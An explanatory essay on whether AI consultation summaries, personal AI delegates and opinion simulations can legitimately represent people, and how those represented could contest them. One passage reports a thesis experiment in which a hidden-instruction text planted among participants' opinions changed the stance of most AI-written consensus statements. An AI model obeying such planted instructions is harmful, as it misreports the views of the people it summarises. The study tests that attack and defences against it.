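# Legitimacy and contestability of AI systems that represent people's views to others

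## What does it mean for an AI system to represent someone's views?

Political representation means bringing people's opinions and interests into decisions made in their absence. Elected politicians, lobbyists, charities and international organisations all do this. AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn to read and write from huge amounts of text) now do some of this work too. They summarise public submissions to a ministry, argue for absent people in online discussions, and predict the opinions of people who were not asked. A represented person is someone whose views an AI system presents to others by reporting, arguing for or predicting them.

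Suppose a resident responds to her city's consultation on a new road by writing that she opposes the road unless it includes a bus lane. Her view can reach the council through a summary of all the responses, an AI agent that argues for her, or a computer model of "residents like her".

### Three routes to the council

An AI synthesis is a summary or group statement that an AI system writes from many people's contributions. Each person responds in their own words. Consult, a tool that the UK government's Incubator for AI built for civil servants, processes responses of this kind. The tool's public record, *Consult* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the steps. A language model labels each free-text response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal. It then draws up topics from batches of responses sorted by that label, merges duplicate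 topics, and rewords the topics so that none implies a stance. Finally, it matches each response to the topics it touches.

The machine therefore contributes a set of categories that no respondent chose. The pipeline would probably label the resident's answer "disagree" and give it a neutral topic such as "bus provision". Both labels are fair, but the pipeline has no field for the "unless" that joins them, so an officer who looked only at the totals would count her as an unconditional opponent of the road. Officials can avoid this loss by going back to the original responses, and DSIT expects them to do further analysis. The resident can read the consultation report if the department publishes one, but she would not normally see her label because members of the public do not use Consult. Other systems of this kind, such as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, draft a statement for a group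 to endorse instead of listing themes.

An AI delegate is an AI agent that takes part in a discussion or vote on behalf of one identified person, as on Habermolt, a public platform that Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe in *HABERMOLT*. Here too the resident supplies the input, usually by answering an interview. When the discussion turns to a question the interview didn't cover, such as whether drivers should pay a toll on the new road, the agent must either stay silent or infer a position from the information it has about her. Any such inference is the machine's addition. Whether she can see what the agent wrote depends on the platform. Habermolt shows users their agents' contributions and lets them edit or withdraw them.

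A simulation is AI output that predicts what a person or group would say, produced without their participation. A planner might describe a woman in her fifties who lives near the route and takes the bus to work, and ask a model what such a person thinks of the road. The planner writes the description or takes it from survey data about other people, and the model generates the opinion without any input from the resident.

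For *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 92 residents of one urban community for about two hours each and built a system that lets officials try out a policy on simulated versions of them. To check the simulations, they had 18 language models predict the answers that 60 of the residents had given on matters such as parking and who should pay for lifts. GPT-4o-mini, with no profile of the resident, got 37.2% right. The best model with a life history and sample answers got 49.7%, and a smaller model that the researchers trained for the task got 51.6%. A resident of that community could expect the simulation to get about half of their answers wrong.

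Most simulations have less information to work with. Chen and colleagues point out that a model given only age, gender and income can simulate a demographic type but not a particular person. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found that synthetic survey respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. The council might read that almost all bus passengers reject the road, and the resident would not know that anyone had asked. Low and colleagues' main complaint about simulation is that the people it imitates cannot see, sanction or correct it.

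### Acting for someone, and portraying them

Definitions usually start with the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who wrote in 1967 that to represent is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Political Representation* calls this inadequate as it stands and says that almost any account of representation includes someone who represents, someone who is represented, some content, an activity, a setting, an audience, and whatever the representation leaves out. In the resident's entry in a synthesis, the omitted part would be that the bus lane was a condition.

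The same entry reports Thomas Fossen's distinction between acting for someone, as a lawyer does for a client, and portraying someone in a certain way, as a painting does. An AI delegate acts for a resident by speaking and ranking proposals in the resident's place. A synthesis or a simulation is closer to a painting. People judge a picture mainly by its likeness, but an agent also needs the right to act for the person it represents.

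Councillors can treat a description of residents' views as if the residents themselves had spoken. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral. People become informal representatives of a group when others treat their statements as the group's own, even if they never sought the role. Salkin says explicitly that this treatment is not a form of authorisation. Something similar could happen with software. If councillors start to say "residents want" when they mean "the model predicted", they give the simulation a standing that no resident gave it.

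Authorisation is the act by which people give someone or something the right to speak for them. The resident comes closest to this when she sets up an AI delegate and sends it into the road discussion. Her authorisation is vaguer if the agent chooses which discussions to join. When she answered the consultation, she invited the council to read her response, but she did not approve a particular summary of it. She has not authorised the simulation at all.

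Accountability is the duty to answer to the people represented, who can sanction or remove the representative. Jane Mansbridge, another political theorist, distinguishes accountability as explaining what one did and why from accountability as facing punishment for doing it badly. A synthesis tool can provide a little of the explanation, since Consult attaches a reason to each topic it assigns, but any punishment has to fall on people. The resident can dismiss her own AI delegate, but if a summary misreports her views, she has to complain to the officials who used the tool or the politicians above them.

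Political theorists disagree about how closely a representative should stick to instructions. A delegate follows the expressed wishes of the people they represent, a view that scholars associate with James Madison, while a trustee uses their own judgement about what is best. Edmund Burke argued for trustees when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774, "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Pitkin thought that both sides were partly right, because the represented must in some sense act through a representative who nonetheless really acts.

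Suppose the council drops the bus lane and offers a tram line instead. A delegate in the theorists' sense would keep opposing the road because the resident asked for a bus lane and the plan has none. A trustee would ask why she wanted the bus lane, decide that a tram serves the same purpose, and support the plan. Either could be a mistake. The term "AI delegate" covers both, because it means an agent that stands in for one person, and its designers can build it to behave either way. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) discusses this design choice for AI systems that decide or recommend on people's behalf.

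### Legitimacy and perceived legitimacy

Legitimacy is the rightfulness of a claim to speak or decide for others. It is judged by reasons, not popularity, though theorists disagree about which reasons count. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected believe the claim is rightful, which a survey can measure. For example, respondents to the questionnaire in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) rate from 1 to 10 how far they trust AI representatives to represent individuals, communities, organisations and worldviews.

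The council could take high scores on such a scale as a sign that it need not expect protests, but not as evidence that anyone had agreed to the arrangement or that the reports were true. The resident may be content with a synthesis that counts her as a plain opponent because she has never seen her entry, while people who dislike AI on principle may distrust a careful summary with open records. Acceptance still has some weight, since it is the standard for judging representatives in the symbolic view, one of the four views of representation that Pitkin describes. The other three concern how the representative got the position, how closely he resembles the represented and whether he serves their interests.

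Accuracy does not settle whether a simulation is legitimate either. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, is developing a test that compares the spread of opinion a model predicts for a group with the spread among its real members. This is worth measuring, but *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government*, a 2025 article in the technology magazine eWEEK, points out that a good score leaves open whether a government should use the simulation at all. Even if a model predicted the resident's answer perfectly, she would have had no chance to add a reason, bargain over the bus lane or change her mind.

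### Contestability, explanation and recourse

A system is contestable if people can challenge what it does and someone is obliged to respond. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formalizes this idea for decisions such as loans. Let *y* be the fact that the decision is supposed to track, with *y* = 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not, and let *d* be the system's decision. In the strongest sense, the applicant can contest the decision whenever *d* ≠ *y*. In a weaker sense, she can contest it when *d* differs from what her true data would warrant, given the level of risk the lender has chosen to accept.

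An applicant who seeks recourse, by contrast, accepts that the refusal was correct. She pays off her debts and applies again, so that the decision changes along with her finances. An explanation only gives her the reasons for the system's decision.

In the resident's case, an explanation might be that the model labelled her response "disagree" because it contains the verb "oppose". That may be true, but it doesn't change the label. Recourse would be advice to write "I support the road with a bus lane" next time, which treats the label as right and her wording as the problem. To contest the label, she would say that it misstates her view and point to the word "unless", and someone would have to look into her objection and answer it.

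A dispute over the resident's own entry should be fairly easy to settle, because she knows what she thinks and her response is on file. The loan applicant lacks this advantage, since nobody can observe at the time of the decision whether a borrower will repay. A simulation of "residents like her" is much harder for her to dispute, because it describes a group and she can vouch only for herself.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the standard techniques for explaining AI decisions, which show how the output changes when the input does, give people weak grounds for a challenge. An odd change shows that the model gets some similar case wrong, which is not enough to overturn the decision in question. Better evidence would be an equally good model that reaches a different result, an error in the input data, or a neglected fact that outweighs the rest. For the resident, that could mean a second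 model that labels her response "agree", a mix-up that put a neighbour's text under her name, or the neglected second half of her sentence.

DSIT argued in 2025, when Consult was still in development, that the tool needs no appeals process because it makes no decisions. It said civil servants could edit the output, and members of the public could go to the department concerned under the usual rules for consultations. Consult does not decide whether to build a road, but it does decide whether a response is recorded as "agree" or "disagree", and the resident would want to contest that decision. Beth Simone Noveck's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) lists contestability by the people represented among the standards that AI-assisted listening should meet.

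To use such a right, the resident would need provenance, a record that links each statement in an output to the contributions it came from. She would also need a way to correct the words that others read as hers. If the officials refused a correction, she could appeal for a review by someone other than the system that produced the disputed text.

### How widely governments use these tools

The OECD and the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung reviewed 50 cases from 22 countries in which AI supported citizen participation. According to the OECD's report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), most governments adopt these tools ad hoc or as pilots, and local government leads in adopting them. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's policy brief of the same title (2026) counts the cases by type. The most common type, with 15 cases, was "sense-making", or software that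 clusters and summarises large amounts of text, followed by virtual assistants with 9 and translation with 8. Some of the sense-making tools help citizens find their way through bills or proposals, so at most 15 cases involved AI synthesis for governments.

The review hardly mentions AI delegates. The main chapter, *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, mentions agents that citizens own and configure only as a future possibility. Its "simulation" category covers images and scenarios, such as a picture of a street without cars, rather than simulated people. The foundation's brief mentions simulated people as a risk, calling them "synthetic citizens". The researchers found their cases through desk research, and the OECD cautions that the findings do not generalise, so the counts cannot show what share of governments uses any of these tools.

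A pilot can grow quickly, as in Britain, where the government reports that Consult has supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments. It plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. The Department for Transport has published an evaluation of its own system, *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation*, and the housing ministry (MHCLG) describes a pilot it has backed for responses to local plans in *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026). Simulation is at an earlier stage. The polling company Gallup is still checking the accuracy of simulated survey answers from the AI company Simile, as Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*.

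## Can a machine legitimately speak for people?

Whether an AI system can rightfully speak for people depends partly on what makes anyone a representative. On one account, a person represents a group if its members appointed her and can remove her. On another, she represents them if she claims to speak for them and they go along with it. On a third, she represents them if her audience treats her as the group's representative. AI delegates, syntheses and simulations meet each of these standards to different degrees.

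### Appointment, claims and audiences

Hanna Pitkin's work made authorisation and accountability the usual tests of legitimate representation, and an AI delegate that a resident sets up and can switch off passes both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these formal tests show whether a representative holds the position properly and set no standard for conduct in it. A delegate that argues feebly for a bus lane passes as easily as one that argues well. Pitkin also expected a representative to act in people's interests and respond to their wishes.

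Switching off an AI agent is also a weak sanction, because it has no seat to lose, unlike a politician who wants to be re-elected. Jane Mansbridge's "selection model" fits AI delegates better. She argues that sanctions often fail with human representatives too, so people should focus on choosing someone who already shares their aims, and then ask for explanations. For the resident, this would mean briefing the delegate carefully and questioning it about its reasons.

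Most international organisations are not accountable to voters, but Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane have listed seven other ways of holding them to account. Several would also work for the people who produce a consultation summary. Managers can discipline the officials who ran the tool, the department can stop paying the supplier, and the press can embarrass everyone involved. However, none of these lets residents hold those people to account themselves. Residents are worse off with a simulation, because they may never learn that it exists.

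In *The Representative Claim* (2006), the political theorist Michael Saward argued that Pitkin took the represented people too much for granted, writing as if anyone who portrays them simply passes on information about them. Saward thinks representatives always portray their constituents selectively, and that each portrayal is a claim others can dispute. For example, before the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply concerned about immigration, but the result did not support this portrayal.

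Saward breaks such a claim into five parts. A maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which relates to a referent. In the road consultation, the officials are the maker, their summary is the subject and the council is the audience. The object is the summary's picture of opinion, such as "residents oppose the road". The referent is the residents themselves, with all their conditions and second thoughts. The object omits some of these, such as the resident's bus lane.

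People can dispute how they are portrayed, which Saward calls "reading back", by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" The resident can do this to an AI delegate if she sees what it writes, to a synthesis if the council publishes enough detail, and to a simulation only if someone tells her about it. Politicians usually make their claims to the people they describe, so those people's silence might be some evidence that they accept the claims. But consultation tools present their summaries to officials, and residents who never saw a summary have not accepted it by keeping quiet.

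A claim to speak for people can silence them by taking over their voice, though Saward points out that it may have the opposite effect. Bus passengers who read in the newspaper that they all reject a road can now organise as bus passengers to deny it. Saward's theory describes how such claims work and initially sets aside the question of which are rightful. The natural extension is that a claim gains legitimacy when the people it describes had a real chance to reject it.

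Andrew Rehfeld's general theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions briefly, requires no such chance, because it defines a representative as whoever the relevant audience accepts as one. The ambassador of a dictatorship represents her country abroad because other governments receive her, whether or not her compatriots voted. As with Wendy Salkin's audience conferral, councillors who accept a summary or any other AI output as the public's voice can make it so without the public's agreement. Rehfeld's theory explains how this happens but does not justify it.

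A group may have no single opinion for a machine to represent correctly. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, show this with seven voters and three options. Suppose four residents rank the road first, then the tram, then no change. Two rank the tram first, then no change, then the road, and one ranks no change first, then the tram, then the road. If the council counts only first choices, the road wins with four out of seven. If it gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the tram wins with 9 points to the road's 8. One model could write that most residents want the road and another that the tram is the most widely acceptable option, and both would be right. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that a synthesis can offer a reasonable picture of the public will but can never settle what that will is.

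### The sceptics' case

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2025) judge language models by whether they serve the purposes of democracy. Democratic procedures affirm that citizens are equals, give them control over those who govern, and let them exercise civic virtue by taking part. They also give losers a reason to accept defeat, allow people to change one another's minds, and draw on what many different people know.

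Accurate summaries of consultation responses could serve all six of these values, because governments could take in far more of what people write. Lazar and Manuali still want a higher standard for software than for civil servants. A civil servant can answer for a mistake, and the biases of many civil servants partly cancel out, whereas one model can repeat the same bias in every consultation it processes. Some of their evidence of poor summaries comes from models of 2023 and 2024, which newer models have surpassed, but the argument about repeated bias applies to good models too.

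Lazar and Manuali object much more strongly to letting a model settle a disagreement. If the road's opponents lose a vote, they can see the count. But suppose a model reads everyone's views and writes the statement that best reconciles them, and that statement favours the road. The opponents cannot inspect the steps that led to it, a second run might produce something different, and they cannot rule out that someone tampered with the input. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason the opponents have to accept the result. Wide support for the statement would not fully answer this, because a statement can win support by being too vague to offend anyone.

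Lazar and Manuali concede that politicians often represent their voters badly and that an AI delegate might follow a person's preferences more faithfully. But they object that such delegates treat preferences as fixed. A delegate that extrapolates from an initial survey gives its owner no chance to revise her answers. Designers could fix that by asking her again, but it is harder to replace meeting people who disagree with her and coming to see the matter from their side. People also don't become better citizens by handing politics to an agent. Lazar and Manuali would therefore keep language models out of formal decisions and use them in the wider public debate, for example to translate, moderate discussions or help people find information.

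Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, take a similar view but are more hopeful about online deliberation. They think AI could help far more people discuss an issue than the 50 to 200 who typically sit in a citizens' assembly. In their view, it should preserve people's agency, encourage mutual respect, include everyone on equal terms and support active citizenship without replacing it. They cite a chatbot that asked people to spell out the arguments for their own views and supplied no information of its own. Participants moved away from extreme positions and felt no loss of agency.

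Enríquez and colleagues distinguish between discovering agreement and generating it. Software discovers agreement when it finds a resident's comment that people on both sides endorse. If it writes the common statement itself, it risks doing the citizens' work for them. This distinction is hard to maintain because they also want models to summarise thousands of contributions, and a summary is a text that no participant wrote.

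They also reject vote delegation, citing experiments on liquid democracy, in which people can pass their votes to someone they trust, who can pass them on again. Delegation did worse than having everyone vote, and worse than letting people abstain. Participants found it hard to judge who would make a good delegate, and a few delegates ended up with many of the votes. This evidence applies only partly to AI delegates, because an agent that serves one person doesn't collect anyone else's vote. But a company whose model runs a million such agents would still have a great deal of influence over the result.

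Revel and Pénigaud argue that a sophisticated synthesis should not replace voting altogether, because a vote makes equality visible. Everyone knows that each ballot counts once, whereas nobody can verify that a model gave every response equal attention. A model also cannot answer for the outcome as an official can, because it will produce a plausible justification for almost anything and bears no responsibility for it. This is also a problem for holding an AI delegate to account by questioning it. They also worry that if people believed a model to be wiser than they are, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it, and authorisation would turn into blind deference.

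Another objection to AI delegates, which also applies to online deliberation among strangers, is that people often work out what they want by belonging to a group, such as a union, a party or a residents' association. Members bargain with one another for years, and those who lose today stay because they may win next time. A residents' association could agree to a new road in exchange for a bus lane, then protest if the council broke its word. Ten thousand people responding separately cannot make or enforce such a deal, however well a model summarises their responses.

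### The defenders' case

Defenders of AI delegates compare them with the representation people have now, which is sometimes close to none. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the shareholder votes with little idea of what the investors want. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors did so in a pilot by the fund company Vanguard.

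*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor in a fund an AI delegate. The investor answers questions about her background and views, some of them open-ended, and can update her answers later. When a company puts a proposal to its shareholders, a language model estimates the probability that each investor would support it. The fund weights each probability by the investor's share of the money in the fund and adds up the results to estimate overall support. It then either splits its votes in that proportion or casts them all with the majority.

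How a fund combines its investors' predicted preferences can change its vote. In a fund with three investors who hold 60%, 30% and 10% of the money, a model might estimate their probabilities of supporting a proposal at 55%, 20% and 10%. Estimated support is then 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.40, so a fund that follows the majority votes no. Fulay and colleagues also allow the fund to round each probability to a yes or a no before adding. The largest investor then counts as a full yes, support rises to 60%, and the fund votes yes.

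Investors can at least see this rule and argue about it, which partly answers Lazar and Manuali's complaint about opaque verdicts. The opaque step is the model's estimate of each investor's opinion. Investors are well placed to check the estimates of their own opinions, but not those of others. Someone who loses the vote can redo the sum but has to trust that the model estimated everyone else's opinions correctly.

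Consent matters a great deal in Fulay and colleagues' proposal. They want investors to be told of each vote and the reasons for it, and to correct their delegate when it has misunderstood them. An investor who can do this, and leave when she likes, has more control over her delegate than over a fund manager.

The proposal becomes more contentious when Fulay and colleagues suggest that future models could predict how an investor would vote if she had the time and knowledge to study each issue. They describe their AI representatives as delegates in the theorists' sense, but one that votes as its owner would if she were better informed is closer to a trustee. It is also harder to correct, because if the investor objects to a vote, the model's designers can reply that she would agree if she had read more. As a remedy for future research to explore, Fulay and colleagues mention showing people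 these reasoned conclusions and letting them decide whether to adopt them.

The proposal to have AI delegates vote for mutual fund investors acknowledges that it adds up separate opinions without any discussion, that the law on who answers for an AI vote is unsettled, and that investors might stop paying attention. It responds to the last worry by arguing that small investors hardly take part now, so there is little engagement to lose, and that explanations from a delegate might even create some. This argument is persuasive for mutual funds, but less so for a town where hundreds of people already write to the council about a road.

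Supporters of "augmented democracy", an idea that César Hidalgo introduced in 2018, argue that software agents would let citizens express views on individual policies instead of choosing between packages of policies. In Brazil's 2022 election, someone who liked Lula's plan for the minimum wage and Bolsonaro's plan for credit to businesswomen had to pick one candidate. Few people have time to judge every policy separately, so an agent would learn a citizen's preferences and predict their views on the rest.

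*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), tests whether language models can predict people's policy choices, using 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians made between pairs of policies. Models trained on half the participants predicted the other half's choices correctly about 70 to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, they were also more accurate than assuming that people always back the proposals of the candidate on their own side of politics. All the models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for graduates than for non-graduates.

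These results are weaker evidence about AI delegates than they seem, because the models predicted people's choices from traits such as age, education and political leaning, without data on their earlier choices. An agent that had learned from its owner might do better.

Gudiño-Rosero is wary of letting such agents decide. Citizens who trust their agents may stop trying to understand what they are voting for, and a government that turned authoritarian could use the stored political profiles to monitor and manipulate people. Outsiders will also try to tamper with the system. In one of the thesis's experiments, an attacker added a single text with hidden instructions to participants' opinions, and a model then wrote consensus statements from them. Without defences, 57.9% of the statements changed stance. The best combination of defences cut this to 20.2%, and statements from evenly divided groups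 were most at risk. The tests concerned group statements from fairly small models, so the figures do not carry over to shareholder voting, but they make it hard to accept Fulay and colleagues' description of AI representatives as "incorruptible".

The thesis concludes that if a system collects political data from individuals, citizens should keep control of the models, the code, the data and the deployment. Each kind of control guards against a different risk. For example, a company could quietly change the model that interprets a citizen's data even if she owns the data, and someone else could decide when the agent votes even if the model is open. Few people could exercise this control alone, so most would need a public body or an association to do it for them, and that body would also have to be accountable.

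If personal agents prove too hard to govern, Gudiño-Rosero suggests modelling elected politicians from their public records instead, mainly to help people understand political positions. He wants people to control how the models are built and used, as well as approve the final output. Like the sceptics, he does not recommend handing political decisions to autonomous AI.

### People simulated without being asked

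A simulation of people who were never asked cannot rely on their consent. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) describes two dangers. An accurate simulation can serve bad ends. For example, a government could use a model of how immigrants respond to policy to design housing support or to plan deportations. An inaccurate simulation can mislead well-meaning officials, and it is difficult to check because nobody can observe the effects of a policy that never came into force.

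Luo and colleagues' first precondition is that officials must not treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical findings. They argue that more data would not solve the problem, because the records that might serve as a check are themselves products of discriminatory policy. Suppose a city ran few buses through a poor district for decades. Its records would show that people there rarely travel by bus, and a model that reproduced this pattern would look accurate. Once such a result enters the policy record, later models may use it as their baseline. Luo and colleagues would allow these simulations a significant role only if the community helped produce the data and the developers checked the model against members' accounts of their own lives and disclosed which differences within the group it cannot capture. Otherwise, the simulation should leave the group out, and the policy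 record should prominently state the omission.

Luo and colleagues also hold that nobody should simulate a population without its participation. They consider it exploitative to take people's experience without their consent and give nothing back. Excluding people also wastes their knowledge, since they can often tell when a model gets their community wrong. Luo and colleagues want community members to help choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model, rather than only review the finished results. Members should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.

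The remaining precondition is accountability. When a simulation contributes to a harmful decision, the developer, the body that commissioned it and the policymaker can each blame the others. Luo and colleagues point out that American anti-discrimination law depends on tracing a decision to an identifiable actor. They want the official record to name who made each important choice, an independent party to validate the model, and those affected to have a clear way to seek redress. Developers should also publish and update reports on how they built and tested the simulation and how officials have used it.

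Asking a chatbot what "a woman in her fifties who takes the bus" thinks of the road meets almost none of the preconditions. Chen and colleagues' simulation of an urban community comes much closer, because residents told their own life stories and the researchers compared the simulation's predictions with residents' real answers. To meet them all, such a project would also need residents to help choose the policies it tests, an outside body to validate it, and a procedure for disputing the results.

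Even then, most members of a large community would not take part personally. A few dozen people would help with the design, and the resident might still be simulated without anyone having asked her. Those few dozen would be speaking for her, so the question of authorisation would apply to them too. It is easier to handle with people, since she can find out who they are and argue with them.

Another difficulty is that a council that has already brought residents together to design a simulation could simply ask them about the road. The simulation would be worth the trouble only for things a meeting cannot do, such as comparing fifty versions of the route or rehearsing the evacuation of a stadium. In these cases, residents are also least able to confirm the results from their own experience. Participation does not remove the danger of misuse either. If immigrants help make a model of their community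 more accurate, the model becomes more useful to a later government that wants to deport them, and the preconditions do not give the immigrants the power to withdraw it.

Gudiño-Rosero's thesis shows why simulation will remain tempting. The choices of about 13 participants explained roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were among all 267. When a model added predicted choices for about 50 more people, the figure rose to roughly 75%. He sees a privacy benefit, because a system could learn what a population wants without a detailed file on every citizen. But most of the people represented in the improved estimate would have had no say in it. A simulation could meet Luo and colleagues' conditions if a community used it to explore its options, but not if it served as a cheap replacement for asking people.

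### Where the two sides part

Both camps want people to be able to understand and correct these systems, but they differ over how much consent can justify. Revel and Pénigaud argue that political consent must be informed, and that people cannot properly agree to a process nobody can interpret. This seems too strict for a personal delegate. People authorise lawyers whose reasoning they cannot follow, and judge them by what they do. The resident could treat her delegate the same way if she saw its votes in time to correct them. The notices in Fulay and colleagues' scheme report decisions the delegate has already made, so a correction might improve the next vote without changing the last one. Her consent would carry more weight if she could preview the delegate's votes.

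A woman who lets an AI delegate vote for her about a local road consents only for herself. A neighbour who loses that vote has not agreed to let software outvote him, and he needs his own reason to accept the result. He might accept losing to people who had thought about the road. But if AI delegates cast most of the votes, he could fairly ask how many of the people they represented knew how their delegates had voted.

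Researchers also disagree about whether taking part should be able to change the person represented. Suppose the resident meets a shopkeeper who needs the kerb for deliveries, and they settle on a bus lane that operates only at rush hour. Their two delegates might reach the same compromise overnight, but the resident would then get a sensible result without having met the shopkeeper or appreciated how much his problem matters. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether models can reproduce the outcome of a deliberation, but even a perfect reproduction would change neither person. Lazar and Manuali consider that a loss in itself. How much it matters depends on whether the people would otherwise have talked. Mutual fund investors almost never do, but neighbours may well, and they have to go on living near each other with the result.

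AI seems easier to justify when it only advises a decision-maker. Revel and Pénigaud accept AI syntheses that inform a decision but reject those that bind it, and Gudiño-Rosero prefers decision support to autonomous decisions. Luo and colleagues apply their preconditions even to simulations that only inform policy, because officials who cannot question a model tend to let it replace their own judgement. Rehfeld's theory suggests that this concern is justified, since an audience can turn advice into the public's voice just by accepting it as such. A summary needs less justification than a vote as long as councillors can check it against the responses and sometimes do. Many councils will buy the software because they have no time to read the responses, so they will rely on the summary to know what residents said.

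## Why should people be able to contest how they are represented?

Four arguments support letting people contest what an AI system presents as their views. The simplest is that they can often see at once when it is wrong. A council that relies on a summary because nobody has time to read the responses will struggle to notice errors that the people who wrote them could spot. The second argument is that nobody should have unchecked power over what others hear in someone's name. The third is that a description of a group helps determine what others believe the group thinks. The fourth is that a bad summary could distort a decision without anyone noticing. None of these arguments gives people a right to overturn every result they dislike.

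### What only the speaker knows

Suppose another resident answers the road consultation with "Great, another road", and the model labels him as agreeing. An official who compares the label with the text may see nothing wrong, but the resident knows he was being sarcastic.

Fewer errors need the speaker to spot them than the argument suggests. A careful official or a second model could spot the "unless" in the response from the resident who wants a bus lane. The speaker's own knowledge matters most when the words are ambiguous, when an AI delegate has filled a gap by guessing, or when a summary keeps a topic but loses the point. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) gives an invented example of a lost point, in which two hundred people discuss urban transport and twelve argue for disabled access. The draft statement mentions "inclusive design", and one of the twelve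 objects that their argument was about wheelchair-accessible vehicles. Software could detect that the draft only loosely resembled their contributions, but a member of the group had to explain what was missing.

People should be asked whether a summary represents them, partly because software may not predict their answers well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 Americans wrote down an opinion and then rated a summary of other people's opinions, including how well it captured their own. General-purpose language models rated a sample of the same summaries against the same written opinions. The correlation between the models' ratings and the people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A small model trained on such ratings reached about 0.48. Newer models may do better, and some of the mismatch is noise because only one person rated each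 item, but these results are poor grounds for letting software certify a summary on people's behalf.

People usually know best what they meant, but they may also have a reason to misstate it. If the council publishes draft totals while corrections are still open, the resident might see that the road has more support and say that she had always opposed it outright. Her original response contains an "unless", so she would be changing her view rather than correcting an error. The council could record her new view with its date, provided it offered everyone the same chance. Zaghouani's design makes such cases easier to recognise because anyone who challenges a clause must submit their original contribution and explain the problem in at most 100 words.

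The sarcastic man's claim is harder to check because his words support both readings. The council should probably believe him. He could have lied just as easily in his original response, so letting him correct it gives him little extra room to manipulate the result unless he has since seen the totals. The council could remove most of that advantage by taking corrections before it publishes the totals.

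### Words spoken at someone else's discretion

One reason to let people contest how they are represented is that nobody can be confident a summary is accurate until the people it describes have had a chance to dispute it. Republican political theory, a tradition that looks back to ancient Rome, offers another reason, which holds even if the summary is perfect.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) explains the idea through the work of the philosopher Philip Pettit. A slave whose kind master never interferes with him is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment, and the slave will probably shape his behaviour to suit the master. Pettit calls this condition domination. One person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make, whether or not they ever do.

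Suppose an AI delegate always argued as the resident would have, but she could not inspect, instruct or dismiss it. The delegate would resemble the kind master, because she would be lucky to have it but would have no control over it. The same is true of a consultation summary that officials could reword whenever it suited them.

The comparison has limits, because a summary does not stop the resident from writing to the newspaper or speaking at a council meeting. The power over her is small while those channels work, but it grows if the council hears residents only through the software. An honest mistake in a summary is also not domination, since on Pettit's account interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. The republican complaint is that officials could deliberately slant the summary and the resident could not stop them.

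It also matters who holds this power. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists in this tradition tend to hold that only agents, beings that act intentionally on beliefs and desires, can dominate. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms might therefore reduce domination, because they have no will of their own, leave less to officials' discretion, and are not swayed by hunger or pride. But Sparks and Jayaram add that people must be able to challenge an algorithm's decisions, or it may carry out the will of its creators. In a consultation, officials keep much of their discretion anyway, since an official who dislikes a summary can change the instructions and rerun the model until it produces a more convenient one. A right to contest therefore has to bind the people who run the system.

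Residents can vote councillors out, but Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that elections guard better against one kind of government mistake than another. Governments can overlook a policy that commonly accepted reasons would support (a false negative), or adopt a policy that serves only a faction as if those reasons supported it (a false positive). Elections guard against false negatives because politicians compete to propose popular ideas. They are less useful against false positives, since a majority can override everyone else and insiders can hide what they are doing. People therefore also need to be able to challenge particular decisions before someone impartial. Pettit compares the people as a whole to the author of the laws, and individual citizens to the editors.

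A summary that wrongly reports support for the road would be very useful to a faction, because it would make the faction's own interest look like public opinion.

A right to contest can have an effect even though few people use correction tools. Pettit thinks citizens can influence governments in the same three ways that newspaper editors influence articles. Editors can reject or change an article, writers who expect this censor themselves, and editors share responsibility even for the articles they leave alone, because they could have stepped in. Similarly, an official who knows that every respondent will see their own entry has a reason to check the labels first. But this works only if people can see what the government is doing and how it justifies it, share some idea of which reasons count, and trust that someone impartial will hear their complaint.

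### Who will actually object?

Objecting takes time and confidence, and some people have far more of both than others. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit, 2004) describes a related problem, using the siting of main roads as one example. When a plan helps many people slightly and harms a few badly, the few have more reason to organise and can do so more easily. Forty households along a proposed route might check every line of a summary of public views on the road, while thousands of drivers who would each save three minutes ignore it.

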